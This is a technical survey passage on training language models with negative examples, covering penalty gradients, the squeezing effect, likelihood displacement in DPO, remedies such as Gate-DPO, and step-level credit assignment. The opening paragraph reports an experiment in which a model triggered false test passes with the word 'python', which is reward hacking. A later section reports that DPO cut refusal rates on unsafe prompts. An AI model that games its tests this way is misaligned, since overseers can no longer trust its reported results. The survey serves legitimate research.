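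A direct test of false passes also found little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about a hundred additional tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but the models trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks. Larger models or longer runs could behave differently. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, however, the model could trigger a false pass with the word "python", and its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent.

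In Xu and colleagues' experiments, then, the more likely reason for NOPO's lead is that negative training keeps the model's answers varied, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. But answers can also become too varied, because the entropy of models trained mainly on failures could rise out of control in long runs. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped training at 150 steps. When entropy began to rise uncontrollably before then, they tested the last version saved before the rise.

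## Where the probability goes when a mistake is penalised

Probabilities sum to 1, so a penalty on one answer always makes at least one other answer more likely. Which answers gain depends on the penalty's formula and on how probable the penalised answer was. The methods described so far use three formulas, which all push the logits in the same direction but differ greatly in strength when the wrong answer is very unlikely or nearly certain.

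### Three penalties on the same answer

Let $p$ be the model's probability for a wrong answer and $p_j$ its probability for some other answer $j$. If each answer counts as a single item with one logit, the softmax function gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_{\text{wrong}}} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_j} = -p\,p_j$$

Minimising $p$ itself, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, moves each logit against the derivative of $p$ with respect to that logit. DPO and NOPO lower $\log p$ instead, which divides these derivatives by $p$. The unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$ divides them by $1-p$.

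| Training minimises | Push on the wrong answer | Push on another answer |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $-p(1-p)$ | $+p\,p_j$ |
| $\log p$ | $-(1-p)$ | $+p_j$ |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | $-p$ | $+p\,p_j/(1-p)$ |

Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and two other answers have 0.3 and 0.1. The three penalties then differ by at most a factor of 2.5. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.001 and the others have 0.749 and 0.25, the penalties differ by a factor of a thousand.

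| Training minimises | Wrong (0.6) | Other (0.3) | Other (0.1) | Wrong (0.001) | Other (0.749) | Other (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.001 | +0.00075 | +0.00025 |
| $\log p$ | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.999 | +0.749 | +0.25 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | −0.6 | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.001 | +0.00075 | +0.00025 |

Only the penalty on $\log p$ stays near full strength for an answer the model would almost never give. DPO's fading weight does not prevent this, because it depends only on how much the model's probabilities have changed since training began. DPO therefore at first pushes down a rejected answer that was improbable from the start at least as strongly as a common one.

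At the other extreme, for a token with a probability of 0.99, the unlikelihood loss pushes with a strength of 0.99 and the other two losses with about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues see the weak push as an advantage, because most near-certain tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary grammar that the model should keep. The unlikelihood loss suits short lists of tokens known to be bad. *RIFT* (2026) favours a penalty on $p$ over one on $-\log(1-p)$ because the derivative of the former with respect to $p$ stays bounded, and argues that this penalty still corrects confident errors strongly. The softmax weakens that correction, because the push on the logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes as $p$ approaches 1.

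Sampling from the current model makes the $\log p$ penalty much safer. The model writes the wrong answer with probability $p$, and each time it does, training pushes the logit by $-(1-p)$. The average push per sample is therefore

$$p \times \bigl(-(1-p)\bigr) = -p(1-p)$$

which is exactly the push from minimising $p$. An answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand samples. In a fixed dataset, the same answer can be the rejected one every time its prompt comes up, and training keeps pushing it down long after the model has stopped writing it.

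Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis carries over to PPO and GRPO, which is true of the direction of the push but not of its size for a single sample. Both algorithms divide a token's probability by the probability it had when the model wrote it, which cancels the factor $p$. The factor reappears only in the average over many samples, so a rare token that happens to be drawn still gets nearly the full push.

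The average push is also largest when $p$ is 0.5, so on-policy penalties act fastest on mistakes that the model makes about half the time. A mistake with probability 0.99 gets an average push of only about 0.01 at first, although the push grows as the probability falls toward 0.5.

### The model's own ranking picks the replacement

A negative example doesn't show which answer would have been right. In all three formulas, the push on every other answer is proportional to its current probability, so the mistake is replaced by the answers that the model already ranked highest.

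The effect on probabilities is more uneven than the pushes suggest. For small changes $\Delta a_i$ in the logits, *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard approximation

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Bigl(\Delta a_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta a_j\Bigr)$$

An answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average change across all answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one full step of the $\log p$ penalty lowers the wrong answer from 0.6 to about 0.44 and raises the other two to about 0.44 and 0.12. The answer that started at 0.3 held 75 percent of the probability outside the wrong answer, but it receives 87 percent of what the wrong answer loses.

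This is a good result if the answer at 0.3 is correct, but if the correct answer is the one at 0.1, the penalty has mostly promoted another mistake. On-policy training can recover, because the model now writes the second wrong answer more often and the labeller can penalise that too. A fixed dataset contains only the first mistake, so the second is never penalised.

Penalising wrong answers one after another works only if the right answer is probable enough to benefit. *ExPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the softmax derivatives: lowering the probability of some samples is ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability. This is consistent with the logic puzzle results in the previous section. CRINGE and FTPO avoid part of the problem by specifying replacements for the penalised output, and FTPO also keeps the remaining logits near their original values.

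### The squeezing effect

When the penalised answer is already improbable, the penalty can take far more probability from other answers than from the mistake. In the example with probabilities 0.001, 0.749 and 0.25, one full step of the $\log p$ penalty raises the top answer from 0.749 to 0.83 and lowers the second from 0.25 to 0.17. The wrong answer loses 0.0008, and the second answer loses about a hundred times as much. The second answer's logit rises, but its probability falls because the top answer's logit rises by more.

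Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that penalising an option's $\log p$ always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. They also report that, among the remaining options, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak or the penalised option is improbable. Both conditions are common when a language model trains on rejected answers that it did not write.

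In a real network, training on one answer also changes the others through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland write the change from one update as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the training example's logits, and $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network's parameters link that example to the observed one. The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, the log-probabilities of the two texts change together, even if only one text is in the training data.

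One experiment used DPO to train small Pythia and Qwen models, with 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, the researchers tracked the probability of answers that training never used, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones. All these answers became less likely during training. Rephrased rejected answers fell faster than rephrased chosen ones, so the models were learning the preference, but even the chosen answers became less likely.

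To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked next token at each position in the chosen answers. Over eight passes through the data, the summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from about −130 to −90.

Penalising an unusual mistake can strengthen a common one, because the lost probability can move to the model's most likely continuation, which may itself be a habitual mistake. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this effect may explain why models sometimes repeat simple phrases after long preference training. They also warn that repeated rounds of training on a model's own output could amplify its biases.

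*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in models that process images as well as text. It traces the effect to "easy negatives", examples where the loss is already small. DPO gives these examples less weight, but still pushes the rejected answer's probability down too strongly.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to something much worse. Earlier work had found that DPO often lowers mathematics scores, which they count as an example of this, since almost any answer other than the few correct ones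 is wrong.

The experiments produced displacement in about the simplest setting possible. Each run used one prompt asking the model to agree or disagree with a statement, with one chosen token and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained, with a different meaning |
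|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The squeezing effect cannot be the whole explanation. At a single position, the push towards the chosen token raises its logit by $1-p_w$ and lowers every other logit $j$ by $p_j$. The push against the rejected token lowers its logit by $1-p_l$ and raises every other logit by $p_j$. Adding the two leaves

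$$+1 \text{ on the chosen token}, \qquad -1 \text{ on the rejected token}, \qquad 0 \text{ on all others}$$

so the squeeze cancels and the chosen token can only gain. In the squeezing example, if the answer at 0.25 were the chosen one, a full step with both pushes would raise it to about 0.48. Razin and colleagues prove that in a model of the kind Ren and Sutherland analysed, training on a single pair of one-token answers never lowers the chosen one.

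Squeezing could still occur in longer answers despite this objection. Once two answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the two pushes act at different positions and need not cancel. But squeezing does not explain the results for "No" and "Never", where there is only one position.

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that training also changes the network's internal representation of the prompt. The network represents the text so far as a vector $h$, the *hidden embedding*, and the final layer computes the logit of each token $z$ as the inner product of $h$ and that token's vector $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. The logit of every other token then rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with that direction.

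A one-dimensional example with made-up values helps explain the result. "No" has the value 1, "Never" has the value 2 because it is a stronger form of "No", and "Yes" has the value −1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $1-2=-1$, which points towards "Yes". Moving $h$ one unit in this direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. Training also changes the tokens' vectors, which raises the logit of "No", so displacement happens only when the effect of moving $h$ outweighs this increase.

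Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give some independent support for an explanation based on related answers in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. When they trained on one pair, the chosen answer and a third answer similar in meaning to it gained probability, while the rejected answer lost probability. When they trained on many pairs in one update, many of the chosen answers lost probability. They attribute this partly to links in meaning between answers, which cause training on one pair to disturb another.

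### A similarity score, and refusals that disappeared

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

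The inner product is large when the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The subtracted term accounts for the part of the update that raises the chosen answer's probability.

They ranked preference pairs by this score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. An earlier proposal, counting the edits that separate the two texts, did not predict displacement. The plain CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so they selected data using a version that corrects for length.

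The safety experiment is the most worrying, because the training was meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and DPO then trained each model on its own pairs. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set.

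Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts both answers were refusals. The refusal that a reward model scored lower became the negative example. This resembles the "No" and "Never" example, with compliance in place of "Yes". Training only on pairs of two compliant answers caused a similar fall in refusals.

These negative examples came from the models themselves, so on-policy sampling alone does not prevent displacement. The problem was the labelling, since many of the rejected answers were not really mistakes. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, training raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are common, and DPO has improved many models without them.

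### Nearly correct answers in reinforcement learning

GRPO also penalises answers that resemble the ones it rewards. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They had three small models write eight answers to each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each one, they made a single GRPO update from the original parameters and checked how much more likely the correct answers became.

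Some correct answers barely gained probability and others lost it, which Deng and colleagues call *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they removed the penalties and kept only the rewards, the gains on many of these problems were several times as large. The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the correct result in the wrong format. Winston's program learned most from such near misses, but it could identify which difference mattered, while GRPO applies the same penalty to every token in a wrong answer.

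Dropping the penalties altogether lowered average performance on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 percent compared with ordinary GRPO, and some correct answers gained less probability without the penalties than with them. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a similar balance in DPO, where the negative half of the loss restrains the positive half early in training and the reverse happens later.

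Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty only on those tokens in a wrong answer where it would most lower the probability of the correct answers in the same group. They estimate this effect for every token from the similarity of the hidden embeddings and of the model's prediction errors. The tokens with the highest estimates often matched key reasoning steps in the correct answers. The method improved mathematics scores for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

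Squeezing can occur in GRPO too. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when the penalised token is not the model's most likely token, the most likely token's logit rises most. Frequently penalising unlikely tokens can therefore make the answers more alike, while penalising the most likely tokens makes them more varied. This may partly explain why training on failures preserved variety in some experiments.

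### What the remedies change

Ren and Sutherland's own remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before running unchanged DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. This makes the model slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect from training on bad answers. After four passes of DPO, its answers beat those of a normally trained model in 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude 3.

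Another common remedy adds the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with a weight $\alpha$. The push towards the chosen answer then has the strength

$$\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\bigr) + \alpha$$

while the push against the rejected answer stays the same. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that with the usual settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the added part is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own. It also never fades, so training can turn into plain imitation and move far from the reference model. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the added term prevented the fall in refusals, but selecting pairs raised refusals more.

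DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, changes the DPO loss only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its original value. It then multiplies that answer's log-ratio by $1+\lambda$. The rejected answer's log-ratio is unchanged, so training can still bring the loss close to its minimum by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, even if the chosen answer's probability also falls.

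Cho and colleagues change the rejected side instead. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. This multiplies the push on its log-probability by

$$\frac{\lambda\,\pi(y_l)}{\lambda\,\pi(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.01 once the rejected answer is a hundred times less probable than before. This largely restores the factor $p$ that the $\log p$ penalty lacks. For a single pair, it also guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, provided every step lowers the loss. But the factor depends on how far the rejected answer's probability has fallen from its value under the reference model, so it still starts at 0.5 for an answer that was already improbable.

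Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, base the reduction on how probable the rejected answer is now. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio in the loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\bigl(50\,(s - 0.1)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens of the rejected answer. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $s = 0.05$, and it never drops below 0.007. It weakens the push against improbable answers. It also slows the growth of the measured gap between the two answers, so DPO's weight fades later and the chosen answer continues to get a push upwards.

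Without the gate, DPO on Pythia-410M lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and of rejected answers by 26.35, and raised that of the most likely answer by 5.85. The fall of 11.90 made the chosen answers about 150,000 times less probable, even though the model's preference for them over the rejected answers increased. The table compares remedies on the same model and data, and gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO.

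| Method | What it changes in the update | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both answers first | Starting probability of the rejected answer | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | Weight of the rejected term, by one schedule for all pairs | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | Stops pushing when the gap between the answers reaches a target | −0.95 | −7.82 |
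| Cal-DPO | Adds a pull that holds the log-ratios near fixed targets | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | Weight of the rejected term, by how improbable the answer is | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO did best, but Cal-DPO, from 2024, was close behind. The exact form of the gate may not matter much. A second version, based on the least probable tokens of the rejected answer, never reduces the rejected term below 44 percent, and it raised the chosen answers slightly more, by 1.30. The threshold needs to be set carefully. When Mouiche and Bahi combined the gate with fine-tuning on both answers and set the threshold to 0.03, the gate barely acted on this model and the chosen answers fell by 5.42.

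### Damage outside the training pairs

Protecting the chosen answer's probability does not necessarily protect the model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured how those abilities changed when Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 549 preference pairs about company filings. The loss was a form of DPO that averages over the length of each answer, plus a term for imitating the chosen answers. Yuan fixed the main test in advance and repeated the training eight times.

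The added term kept the chosen answers at roughly their original probability, as intended. More than 96 percent of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. By the end, the rejected answers' probability per token had fallen about a millionfold in the compressed form of the model used for training. But when Yuan measured the gap at higher precision, it was less than half as large on the logarithmic scale.

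The effect on three other tests with 160 questions each was very uneven:

- Extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section and a date from a passage lost 0.55 percentage points, which counts as no meaningful change under Yuan's criterion.
- Writing a structured request to a software tool lost 3.52 points.
- Sorting a question into one of five categories, with only the category's name as the answer, lost 30 points.

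Extraction accuracy partway through training was 62 percent by strict text matching, because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 99 percent after correcting for such differences.

None of the preference pairs came from the sorting task, and its one-label answers were very unlike most of the chosen answers, which ran to about 200 words. Most of the damage occurred fairly early, while the gap between chosen and rejected answers was still small, and for a time the model often failed to produce a valid category. This is consistent with the penalty squeezing probability towards long analytical prose, but imitating long answers could have had the same effect. Yuan did not run the training without the imitation term and does not attribute the damage to either part of the loss. The rejected answers were also off-policy. Most were good answers that another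 model had shortened and stripped of figures and dates, and the rest had the name of the wrong tool swapped in.

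## Finding the step at which an answer went wrong

A model can correctly multiply \$160,000 by three to get \$480,000 and still get the price of the painting wrong when it adds \$2,000. GRPO and ordinary DPO then penalise the multiplication along with the addition. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a step-scoring model to find the first error in each of 3,000 wrong answers from a mathematics training run. In 88 percent of the answers, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average the correct opening made up 34 percent of the steps. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found that more than 60 percent of first errors in their models' failed solutions came after the 50th step.

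The value of these correct openings is less clear, because a step can be free of errors without bringing the model closer to a solution. Liu and colleagues found eight competition problems, out of 30, that a model failed in all 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. But the model had far more attempts the second time, with up to 32 openings per problem and 32 continuations from each. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with an equal number of attempts, 32 per problem, on 334 problems that their model had already failed 128 times each. The model solved 40 of the problems from scratch and 31 from a correct opening.

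*Credit assignment* is the task of working out which steps caused a success or failure. It requires a way to judge a step other than by whether the final answer was right.

### The chance of success after each step

An influential method from 2024 judges a step by what the model does next. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, started with a fine-tuned model and built their negative examples as follows:

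1. The model attempts each problem many times, and an answer checker picks out wrong solutions.
2. For every step of a wrong solution, the model completes the solution several times from that point. The share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success after that step.
3. The program finds the first step at which this chance is lowest.
4. The solution up to and including that step becomes the rejected answer in a DPO pair, and a correct solution becomes the chosen one.

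If $Q_i$ is the chance of success after step $i$, the *advantage* of the step is the change it makes:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Each step has its own advantage, unlike in GRPO. In the painting problem, suppose again that after the correct multiplication, the model writes the right sum with probability 0.4, the wrong sum 484000 with probability 0.5, and another wrong sum with probability 0.1. Suppose also that it never reaches the correct answer after writing a wrong sum.

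| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (Before the first step) | 0.3 | – |
| Three times \$160,000 is \$480,000 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Adding \$2,000 gives \$484,000 | 0 | −0.4 |
| The painting cost \$484,000 | 0 | 0 |

The rejected answer consists of the first two steps. The last step repeats the wrong number but adds no new error, so the pair omits it.

Setlur and colleagues sampled five completions from each step and counted a success if any was right. This raises the chance of success after the multiplication from 0.4 to $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$, while the chance after the wrong sum stays at 0. This lenient count separates steps that make the problem somewhat harder from steps the model can hardly recover from.

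### Pairs that share their first steps

Setlur and colleagues also proved what such training leads to in an idealised case. Both answers in a pair begin with the same steps and differ only in the next one. The shared steps then cancel in the DPO loss, because they change the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. If step $a$ is preferred to step $b$ with probability $\sigma(A(a) - A(b))$, the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage in place of the reward. The DPO solution from earlier therefore applies to each step:

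$$\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A_i/\beta}$$

A form of reinforcement learning called *advantage-weighted* has the same solution. It trains on the model's own solutions and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\,\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

All the weights in this sum are positive, so a bad step becomes rarer only because better steps at the same point have larger weights.

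In the example, the right sum has an advantage of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and each wrong sum has an advantage of −0.4. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value Setlur and colleagues used for GSM8K, the probability of the right sum rises from 0.4 to about 0.95, while the probabilities of the wrong sums fall from 0.5 and 0.1 to about 0.04 and 0.01. This comparison does not change the probability of the multiplication.

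The algorithm printed in Setlur and colleagues' paper only approximates this. It pairs the faulty opening with a complete correct solution, which may begin differently. The rejected answer then still includes the correct steps before the error, so training can make those steps less likely.

### Twice the data and eight times the data

Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and the harder MATH collection. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on sets of different sizes and compared three ways of using the same problems to improve the models further.

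- Correct solutions that the fine-tuned model wrote itself, up to four per problem, worked about as well as doubling the number of problems. Even with a single solution per problem, the model's own solutions beat those of the larger models by more than a percentage point, probably because they were easier for it to learn.
- Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole right answers with whole wrong ones, did not improve on fine-tuning. Adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent losses.
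- DPO with step-level negative examples worked about as well as having eight times as many problems.

In these experiments, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of training problems. At those rates, eight times the data removes only about 27 percent of the errors on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH. The contrast with ordinary DPO is more important. Both methods used the model's own wrong answers, so on-policy negative examples were not enough, and it mattered which part of the answer training rejected.

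### Bad steps in correct solutions

An answer checker also passes solutions that reach the right result despite a bad step. Setlur and colleagues call such steps *spurious*. In one of their examples, Betty wants a wallet that costs \$100 and has half the money. Her parents give her \$15 and her grandparents twice as much. The model writes that "the total amount of money Betty needs" is 100 × 2 = 200, but doesn't use this figure and correctly concludes that she still needs \$5. Fine-tuning on this solution teaches the model to double the price, which may cause it to get another problem wrong.

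When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on more of its own correct solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. Spurious steps in those solutions may explain this. To test the explanation, they took correct solutions and inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers. A model trained on these altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals, and often produced more such steps. Training the worse model with step-level DPO on its own wrong answers then improved its accuracy by more than 6 percent.

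The same search can also find mistakes in solutions that reach the correct final answer. If the chance of success, estimated from completions, drops sharply at some step, the solution up to that step becomes another rejected answer. Adding these pairs lowered the error rate on MATH at every size of training set.

This works only if the model sometimes fails after the bad step. If it doubles the price of the wallet and still gets the right answer every time, the step looks harmless, and training may even reinforce it. Setlur and colleagues found a related failure in a small GPT-2 model that had to find paths through graphs. Step-level training sharply reduced test errors when it began from a model with little or moderate fine-tuning, but it didn't help when the model had memorised the training graphs, because nearly every completion then succeeded and bad steps looked no worse than others.

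### Self-Explore

Setlur and colleagues took the practical form of their method from *SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Hwang and colleagues sample four completions from each step of a wrong solution and look for the *first pit*, the first step from which all four fail. The steps before the pit become part of the prompt. The rejected answer is the pit alone, and the chosen answer is a correct completion of the same prompt. This pair resembles Winston's near miss because the two answers diverge at the pit.

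Hwang and colleagues varied the pairs for DeepSeek-Math-7B, which shows how much each choice contributes. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Correct completion | First pit only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| Correct completion | First pit and all later steps | 75.89 | 36.82 |
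| Next correct step only | First pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |

Rejecting the later steps as well lowered scores by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, probably because the steps after an error are often sound reasoning from a wrong number. Cutting the chosen answer down to one step lowered scores slightly more, so the gain over ordinary pairs depends on including the full correct continuation as well as on rejecting only the wrong step.

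A pit is not necessarily an error. If the model has a 30 percent chance of success after a correct step, all four completions will still fail about 24 percent of the time. More completions would reduce such false alarms, but raising the number from 4 to 8, 16 or 32 did not improve Mistral-7B on either test. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a step from which the model rarely succeeds may be worth avoiding even if it is correct. This standard depends on the model, since a stronger one might easily succeed from the same step.

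### What the search costs

Sampling five completions from each step of a ten-step wrong solution produces 50 completions, which together contain about as much text as 22 full solutions because completions from later steps are shorter. Setlur and colleagues did this for eight wrong solutions per problem, and estimate that replicating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on clusters of eight H100 GPUs. Hwang and colleagues describe their overhead as minimal, but both studies used short school and competition solutions. For a single wrong solution of 200 steps, the completions would contain about as much text as 500 full solutions. Yang and colleagues say the approach requires a prohibitive amount of computing for current reasoning models.

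Some later work still uses completions to score steps. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) does so because, it argues, step-scoring models are hard to train and unreliable. Other papers look for signs of an important step in the model's own predictions. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) classifies steps by how uncertain the model is when it writes them. This takes almost no extra compute, but uncertainty is at best indirect evidence of an error, and the model may be confident when it makes a characteristic mistake.

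### Scoring steps with a trained model

Liu and colleagues find the first error with a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a solution. Their reinforcement learning method, VPPO, gives every token of a correct answer an initial value of 1. In a wrong answer, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average from these values.

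Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and a third of each wrong answer comes before the error. The average reward is 0.375, so the correct answers get +0.625, the correct openings of the wrong answers get +0.125, and everything from the error onwards gets −0.375. If all eight answers are wrong, the openings get +0.33 and the rest −0.17, whereas with GRPO the model would learn nothing from the group. If half the answers are correct, the values for the openings fall slightly below zero. For a model that has already had instruction training, Liu and colleagues recommend setting these negative values for openings to zero.

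The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests. The two methods in the middle also use step scores, but combine them into one reward for the whole answer.

| | Before | GRPO | Average step score added | Share of correct steps rewarded | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

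VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The methods with a single reward mostly did worse than GRPO, so information about steps helped only when training applied it to individual steps. However, VPPO also rewards correct openings, and the comparison does not show how much of its gain came from this reward and how much from the more precise penalty.

Rewarding the opening of an answer, up to its first error, also taught the model to split its work into many tiny steps, which put more text before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by leaving the last part of each opening unrewarded.

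Scoring the steps made training take only about 1.1 times as long, but the scorer itself must be trained first. It is a process reward model, and Yang and colleagues note that the series it belongs to required roughly three million sampled solutions.

### Letting the model find its own error

The model can also look for its own error. In Yang and colleagues' method, the model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement. Yang and colleagues tested how much these replacements helped on the 334 problems that the model had always failed.

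| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct opening and the wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| The correct opening | 31 | 0.07% |
| The opening and a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| The opening and a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

Removing the wrong step made almost no difference, because on problems this hard the model made another mistake. Penalising that step would have the same problem, since a penalty shifts probability to alternatives the model already favours. Yang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on the opening of the answer and the replacement step, so the model learns a better step and the wrong one is not used as a negative example. They then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems by about 14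 points over the original 4-billion-parameter model.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference solution. The model is told only that its answer was wrong, and it names the first faulty step. It then writes four new continuations from just before that step, in addition to four complete answers, and GRPO compares answers only within each set of four. In the continuations, training rewards or penalizes only the new text. The trained model still writes its solutions straight through and does not learn to reject its own steps while answering.

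This method had the best score on seven of ten tests with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. Restarting from a random step did about as well as GRPO, so the choice of step mattered. On olympiad problems of the kind used in training, however, Qwen scored 25.5 percent with this method, 25.0 with GRPO and 26.0 before any training. The clear gains were on other subjects, but scores there often varied widely between training runs. On programming problems, OLMo reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with this method than with GRPO.

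The model was only moderately good at finding its errors. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the model's restarts on programming problems came early enough to avoid the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7 percent of these cases, compared with 16.3 percent when the part of the answer that was kept still contained the error. The method processed 8 percent more tokens than GRPO but took about 50 percent longer to train, because the continuations can't start until the first answers are finished.

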